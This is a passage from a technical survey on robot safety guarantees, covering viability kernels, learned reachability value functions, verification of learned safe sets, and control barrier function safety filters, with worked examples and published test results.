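A state is N-step capturable if the robot can come to rest within N steps. Suppose z = 1 m, a step takes 0.4 s, and the feet can be at most 0.7 m apart. The distance between foot and capture point then grows by a factor of 3.5 during a step, so the robot can come to rest after one step if the distance at the start is at most 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 m. If d is the largest starting distance from which it can come to rest within N steps, the largest for N + 1 steps is (0.7 + d)/3.5. This gives 0.257 m for two steps and 0.273 m for three, and the values approach 0.28 m. At 0.28 m, the distance grows to 0.98 m during the step, and a step of 0.7 m brings it back to 0.28 m, so the robot can keep stepping without falling but can't come to rest. Beyond 0.28 m, no sequence of steps can prevent a fall.

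In this model, the robot can recover within three steps from nearly every state in the kernel. When its centre of mass is directly above its foot, it can recover from speeds of up to 0.63 m/s in one step, and from at most 0.88 m/s however many steps it takes.

These figures hold for the model, but the real robot swings its arms, bends its knees and places its feet imprecisely. To extend the guarantee to the robot, the designer has to prove a bound on the tracking error (the difference between the robot and the model) and leave a margin for it. If the distance between foot and capture point can be up to 0.1 m larger than planned after each step, the robot is guaranteed to be able to stay upright only if that distance starts at 0.24 m or less, since 0.24 × 3.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.24.

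Position limits also need a margin. If the robot may be up to 0.2 m from the model's position, the model has to stay at least 0.2 m from every obstacle. The error bound must hold for every motion the model is allowed to make. A bound measured during slow walking does not cover a quick recovery step, which is when the robot needs the guarantee most. Because the model leaves out the joints, the designer has to check separately that the legs can make every step it permits without exceeding their torque and angle limits.

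### Navigation with a kernel computed in advance

A mobile robot has fewer variables than an arm, but the obstacles around it may also move. In *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2015) set out to compute a kernel for this case that never includes a non-viable state. The standard grid algorithm for viability kernels can include such states. An action rarely takes the robot exactly from one grid point to another, so the algorithm accepts a state if some action leads close to a viable grid point, even though the actual next state may lie outside the constraint set. The algorithm also checks the limits only at the grid points, so the robot may clip a corner while moving between them.

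They therefore chose the grid to suit the robot. If the robot can accelerate by −a, 0 or a along each axis and holds its choice for ρ seconds, its speeds change in steps of aρ and its positions in multiples of aρ²/2. On a lattice with this spacing, every action ends exactly on a lattice point, and the program also checks the path in between. For the cart with one-second steps, the lattice has points every half metre. From 4.5 m at 3 m/s, full braking takes the cart to 2 m at 2 m/s, then to 0.5 m at 1 m/s, and then to rest at the wall. The limit computed on the lattice is the true one, 4.5 m, whereas the rounded grid game with the same time step needed 6 m.

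To include moving obstacles, the program adds time to the state. But time always increases, so every trajectory eventually passes the end of a finite time axis, and the algorithm would delete every state. Bouguerra and colleagues found two cases in which a permanent guarantee is still possible. If the obstacles eventually stop or leave, the program can hold time constant from then on. If they repeat their movements, it can reset time after each cycle. In all other cases, the method can guarantee safety only up to the end of the time axis.

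In the later paper, Bouguerra and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated scenarios with a disc-shaped robot that moves in a plane. In one, the robot, like an aircraft, could not stop and had to fly through corridors too narrow to circle in. In others, it had to get past a descending compactor, go back and forth through a revolving door, keep a moving target in view, or stay out of the sight of patrolling guards. Computing the set took 6 to 20 minutes per scenario in Python on an ordinary laptop. The program also stored the safe actions for each state, so the robot only had to look them up and pick one, for instance the one that brought it closest to its goal. The robot never broke a limit in any scenario.

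Earlier methods for avoiding states from which a collision is inevitable tested a few evasive manoeuvres, such as braking or circling, and rejected a state if none of them worked. These methods require choosing the right manoeuvres, which is difficult in the compactor scenario. Computing the kernel avoids this choice, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables and has to be repeated for every new layout. The simulated robot also had an exact model and was given the future motion of every obstacle. If a pedestrian stopped the revolving door halfway, the door's motion would no longer be periodic, as the method assumes, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

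## Learned approximations and what they can promise

A neural network can approximate a safety value function without a grid by taking a state as input and returning an estimate of its value. The size of the network needed depends on how complicated the function is rather than directly on the number of state variables. Researchers have trained such networks for humanoid robots with 29 joints. However, a network may class a non-viable state as safe, and training alone doesn't bound how often this happens. Researchers who call a learned set safe may have proved that it is controlled invariant, bounded the probability of a failure, or only observed that the robot did well in tests.

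### The safety Bellman equation

Papers on learning usually measure harm instead of distance. The harm h(x) is positive when the robot is breaking a limit and zero or negative otherwise. For the cart, h = −d. Let H(x) be the largest harm reached from state x onwards if the robot acts as well as it can. H is the safety value function V with its sign reversed, so a state is viable if H(x) ≤ 0.

Without disturbances, H satisfies the safety Bellman equation

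H(x) = max{h(x), minᵤ H(f(x, u))}.

The worst harm is the larger of the harm now and the worst harm later, and the robot picks the action that makes the later harm smallest. When there are disturbances, it picks the action that minimizes the worst later harm across all possible disturbances.

If a function satisfies this equation exactly, the states where its value is zero or less form a controlled invariant set, even if the function is not the true H. When the value at x is zero or less, both terms on the right are zero or less, so x obeys the limits and some action leads to another state with a value of zero or less. The true H is the smallest of many solutions. For example, if the harm can never exceed 100, the constant function 100 is also a solution, but it classes every state as unsafe.

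A learning program improves its estimate by repeatedly replacing the left-hand side of the safety Bellman equation with the right-hand side. To guarantee the same solution from any starting point, this update must be a contraction, which means that it shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by a fixed factor. It is not a contraction, because it leaves the constant estimates 100 and 200 unchanged and so never brings them closer together.

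Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, obtained a contraction by adding a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

H(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), minᵤ H(f(x, u))}.

Each update now shrinks the difference between two estimates by at least the factor γ. This made it possible to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial runs and needs no formula for the dynamics. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

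### The discount makes the set too large

The discount biases the result in the dangerous direction, by underestimating the harm. Putting the true H into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)h + γH, which is never more than H because h never exceeds H. Further updates can only lower it. The states that the discounted solution classes as safe therefore include the whole viability kernel and usually some non-viable states.

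For the cart, the size of this error is easy to work out:

| Discount factor γ | Control period | Smallest distance classed as safe at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 3.83 m |
| 0.99 | 1 s | 4.43 m |
| 0.99 | 0.1 s | 4.06 m |
| 1 (no discount) | any | 4.5 m |

From 4.06 m, a cart under full braking still hits the wall at almost 1 m/s. The same γ causes a larger error at the shorter control period because the program discounts the crash over 30 steps instead of three. A designer who shortens the control period must therefore also move γ closer to 1. Programs often raise γ during training, but the contraction weakens as γ approaches 1.

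*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of this work, describes a different discounted equation that contracts faster. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 method for adding the discount ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses formulations that contract while preserving the meaning of the reachable set. The older equation is still in use, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of it with disturbances.

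### Training on the equations of motion

If the designer has a formula for the dynamics, the network can learn from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation without solved examples. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns V. At randomly chosen points, the program measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the error. A constant function could also satisfy the equation, so a second term in the training objective requires V to equal ℓ at the end of the horizon. Training starts at the end of the horizon and gradually extends to earlier times.

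The equation contains the slopes of V, so the network must approximate these accurately too. The common type of network, built from straight-line pieces, has a slope that is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin instead built their network from sine functions, which also gave them better slopes for choosing the emergency action. They applied the method to a multi-vehicle collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten.

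DeepReach has no discount, so it avoids the bias that discounting introduces, but like a grid solution it covers only the horizon it was computed for. A small error in the equation at the sampled points also does not bound the error in V between them.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal linked this kind of training to model predictive control in 2025. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) combined the equation with training examples from a search. For many robots, the best action at any moment lies at a corner of the allowed range, as full braking does for the cart, so the search tries only sequences of these extreme actions. The values it finds are the training examples. This method replaced the grid solver for systems with up to 13 state variables.

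Derajić also built one safety property into the networks. V can never exceed ℓ, so he wrote V as ℓ minus a correction and let the network learn only the correction, which it cannot make negative. However badly the network estimates the correction, it cannot class a state inside a represented obstacle as safe, but it can still class a non-viable state as safe. For the cart at 3 m/s, the correction should be 4.5 m. If the network returns 3.9 m, it classes a cart 4 m from the wall as safe. The construction therefore proves that the set excludes the represented obstacles, but not that the set is invariant. The evidence that the robots can avoid collisions comes from simulations and hardware tests.

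### Learning from falls

Reinforcement learning with the discounted equation can be slow, because each update carries information back only one step. If a humanoid falls 50 steps after a push, the program needs many updates before its estimate at the moment of the push reflects the fall. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks ahead a random number of steps, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The training target is the worst harm during those steps. It also takes account of the network's own estimate for the final state, with a probability that shrinks as the look-ahead grows.

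They prove that this update is a contraction and that its solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1. They also prove that the solution never exceeds the true harm, so any remaining bias is still towards calling states safe. H here describes a fixed walking policy, so the set contains the states from which that policy stays safe. Another policy might keep the robot safe from more states.

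In the tests, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to keep its balance or avoid obstacles. The researchers pushed the real robot or threw balls at it. For the states from which the robot later broke a limit, the table gives the share that the network had classed as safe.

| Test | One-step discounted training | Multi-step training | Training on the outcomes of whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 49.31% | 0.21% | 0.09% |
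| Balance on rough ground, simulated | 59.68% | 6.49% | 2.71% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 60.47% | 6.12% | 2.05% |
| Balance on flat ground, real robot | 45.21% | 20.31% | 19.92% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.20% | 30.54% | 23.21% |

All the networks learned in simulation. On the real robot, even the one trained on complete outcomes missed at least a fifth of the dangerous states, so better learning in the simulator would not have removed most of the error. The labels are also estimates, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a run would stay safe. They prove results about the training method, but for the trained networks they report only rates measured in tests.

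### FAITH

A program that has only a safety value for each state must predict where an action leads before it can judge that action. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead learns Q(x, u), the worst harm if the robot takes action u in state x and then acts as safely as it can. The program accepts u if Q(x, u) is at or below zero, with an optional margin, and needs no model of the dynamics.

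FAITH trains four networks together. The first estimates Q with the discounted equation, and the second outputs the action with the lowest Q, which the equation requires. The third, the filter, takes the state and a proposed action and returns a corrected action. Its training penalises large corrections and any action whose estimated Q is too high, and the weight on the second penalty grows during training. The fourth, the task policy, proposes the actions. It learns from the task reward alone, but the filter corrects its actions during training, so it learns to work within the filter's limits. Only the task policy and the filter run on the finished robot.

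If no action passes, the filter still returns one. The penalty pushes it towards the action with the lowest estimated harm, so no separate recovery mode is needed. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a perfect filter, the best task policy achieves as much reward as the best safe policy, but the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

The first test of FAITH used a cart between two walls, each 1 m from the centre, with a reward for getting close to a point beyond either wall. The exact kernel is known for this problem. Of 4,096 starting states, 350 were non-viable. FAITH kept the cart within the limits from every viable state, and from the non-viable ones its average peak harm matched that of the optimal controller. The result depended on the training settings. With a quarter of the final penalty weight, almost no run was safe. When the program no longer used the second network's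 cautious actions to collect experience, the safety rate fell to 84 per cent on average and varied widely between training runs.

In the main test, a simulated G1 humanoid with 29 joints had to stay out of certain regions, such as the space around a person. In Walking-Avoid, the robot had to follow a commanded velocity. In Push-Avoid, it was also pushed at the start. The comparison controllers used a reduced-order model, which treats the robot as a disc of radius 0.40 m that can change its velocity instantly. They limited how fast the commanded velocity could bring this disc towards a region, and a gain of 0 forbade any approach. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

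| Controller | Walking-Avoid: safe | Return | Push-Avoid: safe | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Reduced-order, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Reduced-order, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Reduced-order, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Reduced-order, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

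In Walking-Avoid, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return, the total reward for the task. Two of the much simpler reduced-order controllers were just as safe but had lower returns. The reduced-order controller with a gain of 1 had almost the same return as FAITH but failed in about 12 runs, compared with FAITH's two. FAITH's advantage here is therefore small. Its two failures also show that the learned set is not a kernel, because the robot started at rest outside the regions and could have stayed safe by standing still.

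In Push-Avoid, FAITH's lead of 0.93 percentage points over the best reduced-order controller could be due to chance, and its return was about a third lower. The researchers defined safety as keeping out of the protected region, so a fall counts as safe if the robot lands outside it, and FAITH learned to let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the region. In the runs where every controller failed, the robot entered the region about 40 per cent less deeply on average with FAITH than with no filter, and 7 per cent less deeply than with the best reduced-order controller.

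In trials with boxes in place of the person, a real G1 recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues report these trials only qualitatively, without failure counts, and did not measure the effects of sensor noise and delays. They also state that FAITH has no formal guarantee because of the discount, the finite penalty weight and learning errors. Its results are test rates, which do not cover how hard the robot hits someone or what injuries follow.

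### Arms and camera images

For an arm, a network can learn the edge of the kernel directly. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete represent this edge as the highest safe speed for each posture and direction of movement. An optimisation program can find this speed for many sampled postures and directions, and the network learns to predict it for the rest. For the cart, this function is √(2d).

Each training example comes with a motion that stops the arm in time, so the example is sound up to the accuracy of the optimisation. The network's predictions between examples have no such guarantee. A designer can reduce every predicted speed by a fixed percentage. After a 10 per cent cut, the predicted set stays inside the kernel if the network never overestimates the speed by more than 11 per cent. The designer would still have to prove that limit, and even then the smaller set may not be controlled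 invariant.

Some hazards, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to express in joint angles or distances. In latent-space reachability, a network called a world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier marks the latent states that show a failure, and the program solves the discounted safety equation with the latent state in place of x.

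The equation works only if the latent state contains as much information as the true state. A single photograph does not show the cart's speed, so a latent state made from one image would give the same value to a cart that can stop and a cart that can't. Several images in a row may reveal the speed, but they would still not show a hidden object or a worn brake. A world model also does not come with a bound on its prediction error, so there is no disturbance set W to use in a proof. Unless someone supplies a bound, the only evidence of safety is the failure rate in tests.

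### Checking a learned set

To prove that a learned set is controlled invariant, a designer has to show that every state in it passes the one-step test. Chen and colleagues point out that training usually enforces this kind of condition only at sampled states. Neural-network verification checks whole regions instead. The verification program takes a box of states, computes guaranteed bounds on where a chosen action can lead, and passes these bounds through the network layer by layer to bound its output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the box, as in the interval method.

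For example, one calculation can cover the infinitely many cart states with a distance of 4.9 to 5 m and a speed of 2.9 to 3 m/s. After 0.1 s of full braking, the distance is at least 4.605 m and the speed is at most 2.9 m/s, so the spare distance d − v²/2 is at least 0.4 m.

Boxes on the edge of the kernel are harder to verify. Full braking keeps the spare distance exactly constant there, so any looseness in the bounds makes the test fail, however small the boxes are. The designer needs a set with some slack. If the set is computed for brakes of 0.9 m/s², the stronger real brakes move the cart further inside it at every step, but the required distance at 3 m/s rises from 4.5 m to 5 m. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid.

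A bound on the network's error would not by itself guarantee that a safety filter always finds an action it accepts. If the estimate of V is never wrong by more than ε, every state with an estimate of at least ε is viable. But the estimate may be too high at one step and too low at the next. A filter that requires an estimate of at least ε could then reject every action, even though the robot still has a safe one. The robot needs a recovery controller for these cases, and the designer has to check that controller too.

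When a proof is out of reach, sampling can bound a probability. The designer draws N starting states at random, runs the recovery controller from each in simulation, and notes the network's estimate of V for every run that fails. Let δ be the highest of these estimates. Then, with confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new random state has an estimate above δ and still fails is at most p, where

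(1 − p)ᴺ = β.

A bound of 0.1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence requires 4,603 runs, whatever the number of state variables. A bound of one in a million requires about 4.6 million runs.

FAITH's tests recorded two failures in 4,096 runs. If the runs are independent, the failure probability is below about 0.15 per cent per run, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds for runs of the same length from the same simulator, with starting states and commands drawn in the same way.

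An error rate measured by random sampling is a poor guide to how often a controller will meet the errors if its task drives it toward them. Suppose a network puts the edge of the cart's kernel 10 cm too close to the wall. On a 10 m track, random sampling hits the misjudged strip only about once in a hundred tries. A policy rewarded for speed will drive up to the edge repeatedly, as FAITH's did in the two-wall test, and can enter the strip every time. The designer should therefore sample from the states that the finished system visits, and sample again whenever the task policy changes.

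### Proving safety for a filter with learned parts

A network with a simple structure is easier to check. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints as the learned filter. Reinforcement learning chooses the constraints. To certify the filter, a second program searches over all states in a given set and all proposed actions for the next state furthest outside the set. If no next state lies outside, the set is invariant under the filter.

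Solving this second problem exactly is hard, so Yin and colleagues propose using sums of squares to bound the worst case. The certificate applies to linear dynamics without disturbances and requires a known model, although the training does not. It also assumes that the filter fully solves its optimisation problem at every step, since a filter stopped after a few iterations may return a different action. The worst-case search skips any state where the learned constraints contradict each other and does not test the action against the actuator limits, so a designer has to check separately that the constraints are compatible and that the actuators can deliver the action.

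The learned filter had no violations in any reported simulation test, each with 100 runs. Yin and colleagues' theorem could prove invariance, but they do not report a computed certificate for any of the filters they trained, so the published results are test rates.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, construct a safe set without verifying a neural network. They start with a small base set around a resting or steady state and a simple controller that provably keeps the robot in that set. They then use reinforcement learning to train a backup policy to bring the robot into the base set quickly without breaking a limit. The safe set consists of all states from which a simulation of the backup policy reaches the base set within a fixed time T and obeys the limits on the way. Following the backup policy from any of these states keeps the robot in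 the safe set, so the safe set is controlled invariant however poorly the network has learned.

For the cart, the base set could be the states at rest. If the learned backup policy brakes at only 0.8 m/s², a cart that starts 5 m from the wall at 3 m/s hits it in simulation, so the program leaves that state out of the safe set even though it is viable. A poorly trained network therefore makes the safe set smaller but never unsafe. During operation, a filter corrects the task policy's actions so that the backup policy can always keep the robot safe.

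With a longer T, the learned set for a simple vehicle with three state variables covered 98.18 per cent of the kernel computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, on the cross-section the researchers examined. They also tested a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables on a vertical loop whose top lay above a 3 m ceiling. The quadrotor could recover from 84 per cent of relevant states with the learned backup policy, compared with 60 per cent with a hand-designed one. The average position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m because the larger set of recoverable states left more room for the manoeuvre. The quadrotor never broke the limit in 10,000 runs, and each decision took 0.62 ms. When the researchers removed the filter after training, no run was safe, so the guarantee requires both the policy and the filter.

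This is a proof of invariance, but it assumes that the dynamics are known exactly, that there are no disturbances, and that the quadrotor starts inside the set. A gust of wind or a heavier battery would violate these assumptions. The program also checks the simulated path only at certain moments, so the proof needs a bound on how much the path can change between checks.

In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) allow for disturbances. They train the recovery policy against a second network that learns to choose the worst disturbances. The guarantee relies on a check at every step rather than on this network, which may miss the worst case. An optimisation program computes a tube around the planned recovery that contains the robot's path under every disturbance within the bound. The filter accepts an action only if the tube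 stays within the limits and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe. Li and colleagues claim a lasting robust guarantee with much less computation than planning the whole recovery online. They demonstrate the method on a numerical example. The designer still has to supply the final region, its controller and a correct bound on the disturbances.

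## Filtering each action with a precomputed set

A designer who has a controlled invariant set still needs a safety filter, which is software that keeps the robot in the set while an unverified policy does the task. At every control step, the filter receives the state and the policy's proposed action and decides which action to send to the motors. If there are only a few possible actions, it can look up the safe ones in a table, as the shields for finite games do. For continuous actions, designers use one of two methods. A take-over filter passes the policy's actions through until the next one would take the robot out of the set, then hands control to a backup controller. A closest-action filter replaces an unsafe action with the safe action nearest to it.

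### Taking over at the boundary

The basic take-over filter in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues predicts the next state under the proposed action. If that state is in the set, the filter passes the action on; otherwise, it sends the backup controller's action. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. The set must be positively invariant under the backup controller because the filter relies on that controller alone to keep the robot inside. For the cart, full braking is a suitable backup.

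Suppose the cart is 5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, the control period is 0.1 s, and the policy always proposes full acceleration. The filter brakes fully for six periods, which slows the cart to 2.4 m/s. The cart then has just enough room for one period of full acceleration, so the filter allows it and then brakes fully again. Hobbs and colleagues call this switching "chatter" and note that it can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant. A designer can reduce it by latching the filter, so that the backup stays in control until the robot meets a separate release condition.

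The F-16 fighter has a latched take-over filter called Auto GCAS, which simulates its recovery manoeuvre in flight instead of storing a set. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that took over needlessly. To find out when a take-over was justified, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From these tests, they decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

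### The closest permitted action

In the same state, 5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, a closest-action filter would let the cart accelerate at 0.65 m/s², the largest safe value. This filter searches all available actions, so it works with any controlled invariant set and needs no backup controller. But if it only tests whether the next state is in the set, it still intervenes abruptly, because after one period at 0.65 m/s² the cart has no spare distance left and only full braking is safe.

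A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Let b(x) be a smooth function that is zero or positive in the set and negative outside it. The robot stays in the set if b never falls when it is zero. The barrier condition also limits how fast b may fall when it is positive:

ḃ(x, u) ≥ −c b(x).

Here ḃ is the rate at which b changes under action u, and the gain c is a positive number that the designer chooses. As the robot nears the edge of the set, b gets smaller and the limit on how fast it can fall gets tighter. After t seconds b is at least b(0)e^(−ct), which is never negative. More generally, any increasing function of b that is zero when b is zero can replace c b.

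For many robots the rate of change of the state has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so the barrier condition is linear in the action. If the policy proposes u_p, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + c b(x) ≥ 0 and u in U.

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve within a control period. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies such programs to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

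For the cart, let b be the spare distance d − v²/2. Its rate of change is −v(1 + u), so while the cart is approaching the wall, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ −1 + c b/v.

Full braking always satisfies this condition. With c = 1 per second, a cart coasting at 3 m/s must start slowing down 7.5 m from the wall. With c = 10 per second, it may coast until it is 4.8 m away, close to the limit of 4.5 m.

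As with ellipsoids, a guarantee for continuous control may not hold for a digital controller. With c = 10 per second, the filter permits an acceleration of 0.667 m/s² when the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s. If the cart holds this acceleration for 0.1 s, its stopping distance will exceed its distance to the wall by about 6 mm. A digital filter should therefore apply the condition to the predicted next state or add a margin.

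### A barrier that the brakes cannot hold

A barrier b is valid if every state with b ≥ 0 obeys the safety limits and has an action within the actuator limits that satisfies the barrier condition. On the edge of this set of states, where b = 0, the second requirement means that some available action stops b from falling. For this reason, *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes finding a barrier as equivalent to finding a description of a controlled invariant set. Writing down a barrier condition for an arbitrary function does not guarantee that the set where the function is nonnegative is controlled invariant.

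Designers often start with the distance to the obstacle, setting b = d. The barrier condition then limits the approach speed to k times the distance, where k is the gain. With k = 1 per second, the rule is v ≤ d. The reduced-order controllers in FAITH's tests also limited the approach speed. Limiting the speed this way is enough if the controller can set it instantly, but the cart's controller can only change it gradually.

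To enforce the rule on the cart, the designer turns it into a separate barrier, b = d − v. The rate of change of b is −v − u, so on the edge of the set, where v = d, the cart must brake at d m/s² or more. Its brakes are strong enough for this only when the cart is within 1 m of the wall.

| State on the edge | Braking that the rule needs | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m, 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s² | 0.32 m | the filter works |
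| 1.5 m, 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.13 m | the cart can stop, but the filter has no permitted action |
| 3 m, 3 m/s | 3 m/s² | 4.5 m | a collision is inevitable |

Between 1 and 2 m, the state on the edge is still viable, but no available action satisfies the barrier condition. Beyond 2 m, the stopping distance v²/2 is greater than d, so the rule allows states from which the cart cannot stop in time.

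The filter can also have no allowed action before the cart reaches the edge. With c = 1 per second, the barrier condition is u ≤ d − 2v, so a cart coasting at 3 m/s has to start braking 6 m from the wall. When it is 4.2 m away and moving at 2.6 m/s, the condition requires braking harder than 1 m/s², and the program has no solution. If the software then brakes fully, the cart stops about 0.8 m from the wall. If it instead carries out the policy's proposal, and that proposal is to coast, the cart hits the wall at 2.6 m/s. A cart coasting at 5 m/s hits the wall in either case, because the filter does not intervene until the cart is 10 m away and the cart needs 12.5 m to stop.

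A program that omits the actuator limits can have a solution even when the robot has no safe action. At 3 m from the wall and 3 m/s, the solution is to brake at 3 m/s². The brakes deliver only 1 m/s², so the cart hits the wall at 1.7 m/s even though the software reported no error.

### Repairing the barrier

Changing c cannot fix this barrier, because b is zero on the edge of the set and c drops out of the condition there. The designer has to change the set. Under the rule v ≤ kd, staying on the edge requires braking of kv, so k can be at most the available braking divided by the top speed. For a top speed of 3 m/s, the largest allowed k is 1/3 per second. This k makes the barrier valid, but the robot must then keep a distance of at least 9 m at 3 m/s, which is twice its stopping distance.

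Some papers compute suitable gains. *Feedback Optimization with State Constraints through Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives gain thresholds above which the quadratic program always has a solution. However, the program chooses how fast the input changes, and the proof places no limit on that rate, so a designer would have to check that a robot's actuators can change the input that fast.

Another repair adds a constraint that keeps the robot away from states where the program has no solution. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, look for a constraint that is always compatible with the existing ones and demonstrate it on adaptive cruise control. For the cart with b = d − v and c = 1 per second, a permitted action exists if v ≤ (d + 1)/2. If this condition is made a second barrier, the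 cart has to brake at only v/2 at the barrier's edge, so the combined filter works for speeds up to 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s. At 2 m/s the filter requires a distance of 3 m, while the cart needs 2 m to stop.

If the designer already has a controlled invariant set, they can derive the barrier from it. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear dynamics and a convex set with the origin in its interior. The barrier's value b depends on how far the set can shrink towards the origin before its edge reaches the current state. If the set can shrink to 80 per cent of its size, b is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. For example, suppose a cart moves between two walls 10 m apart, and the origin is the state where it is at rest in the middle. Then b is 0.5 when the cart is at rest 2.5 m from a wall, and about 0.05 when it passes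 the middle at 3 m/s.

At every step, their filter requires

b(x⁺) ≥ (1 − s) b(x), with s between 0 and 1.

At s = 1, the filter only checks that the next state is in the set. A smaller s makes the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly.

An action that satisfies this condition always exists. Suppose the state is on the edge of the set shrunk to 80 per cent. Dividing the state by 0.8 gives a point on the edge of the full set. From that point, some available action keeps the state in the full set. Because the dynamics are linear, 80 per cent of that action keeps the real state in the shrunken set, so b does not fall. The actuators can deliver the reduced action because their limits form a convex set that includes zero. The same argument holds for every s, so tuning the filter cannot make the program unsolvable.

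Wabersich and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables. Computing a zonotope for the set took about a second, while a standard polyhedral method had not finished after 24 hours. The filter took 3.4 ms per step on average. On a real electric motor with two state variables, they solved the quadratic program in advance for every case and stored the answers, so the filter needed at most 28 microseconds of each 150-microsecond control period. They also describe a neural-network version for computers that cannot run an optimisation program at every step. This version guarantees only that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the set, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the network's error.

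### Two valid barriers can conflict

A robot often has several barriers, one for each obstacle or limit, and the program has to find one action that satisfies them all. The intersection of the separate sets may not be controlled invariant, as with the two obstacles at the fork.

In an example from Breeden and Panagou, a robot is 0.25 m from a corner where two walls meet at a right angle, and is moving straight towards it at 1 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, at up to 1 m/s² to either side. It can just avoid the left wall by braking fully and accelerating fully to the right, and it can just avoid the right wall by braking fully and accelerating fully to the left. Each of these is the only action that satisfies that wall's barrier, so no action satisfies both. The collision is inevitable because braking in a straight line takes 0.5 m.

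To prevent such conflicts, Breeden and Panagou design each barrier as if the actuators were weaker. Under certain conditions on the barriers, the actions that satisfy them separately then combine into one that the real actuators can deliver. In the corner, each barrier was designed as if the robot could brake and swerve fully at the same time. If each is instead designed for half the braking and half the swerving, the two actions add up to full braking in a straight line. Each barrier then requires the robot to be 0.5 m from the corner at 1 m/s, which is exactly the distance it needs. Where this method is not enough, they use an iterative algorithm to remove the remaining conflicting states.

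Some compatibility proofs do not cover actuator limits. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that the program always has a solution for upper and lower limits on several outputs, but it does not limit the size of the input, so the constraints can still conflict if the motors are too weak. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that two of its constraints can conflict only when the thrust points straight at an obstacle. These states have zero volume and the quadrotor can leave them immediately, but the filter has to relax one constraint while the quadrotor is in them.

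Take-over filters face the same conflict when two monitors trigger different manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that responds to the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may leave its permitted flight area to avoid hitting the ground. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that prevents both, but it costs much more to develop.

### Filters under vision-language-action policies

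A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motion commands for a robot. Since late 2025, researchers have applied barrier filters to the outputs of such policies to keep robot arms from knocking things over. Three of these filters, described below, use quadratic programs that don't include actuator limits, and none has a proof of invariance under those limits.

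The earliest of the three is AEGIS, which *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds to an existing policy without retraining it. A vision-language model names the object that the arm is most likely to hit. AEGIS then locates this object with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and the barrier is based on the distance between the two. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not hit the object if perception is accurate and the ellipsoids fully enclose both.

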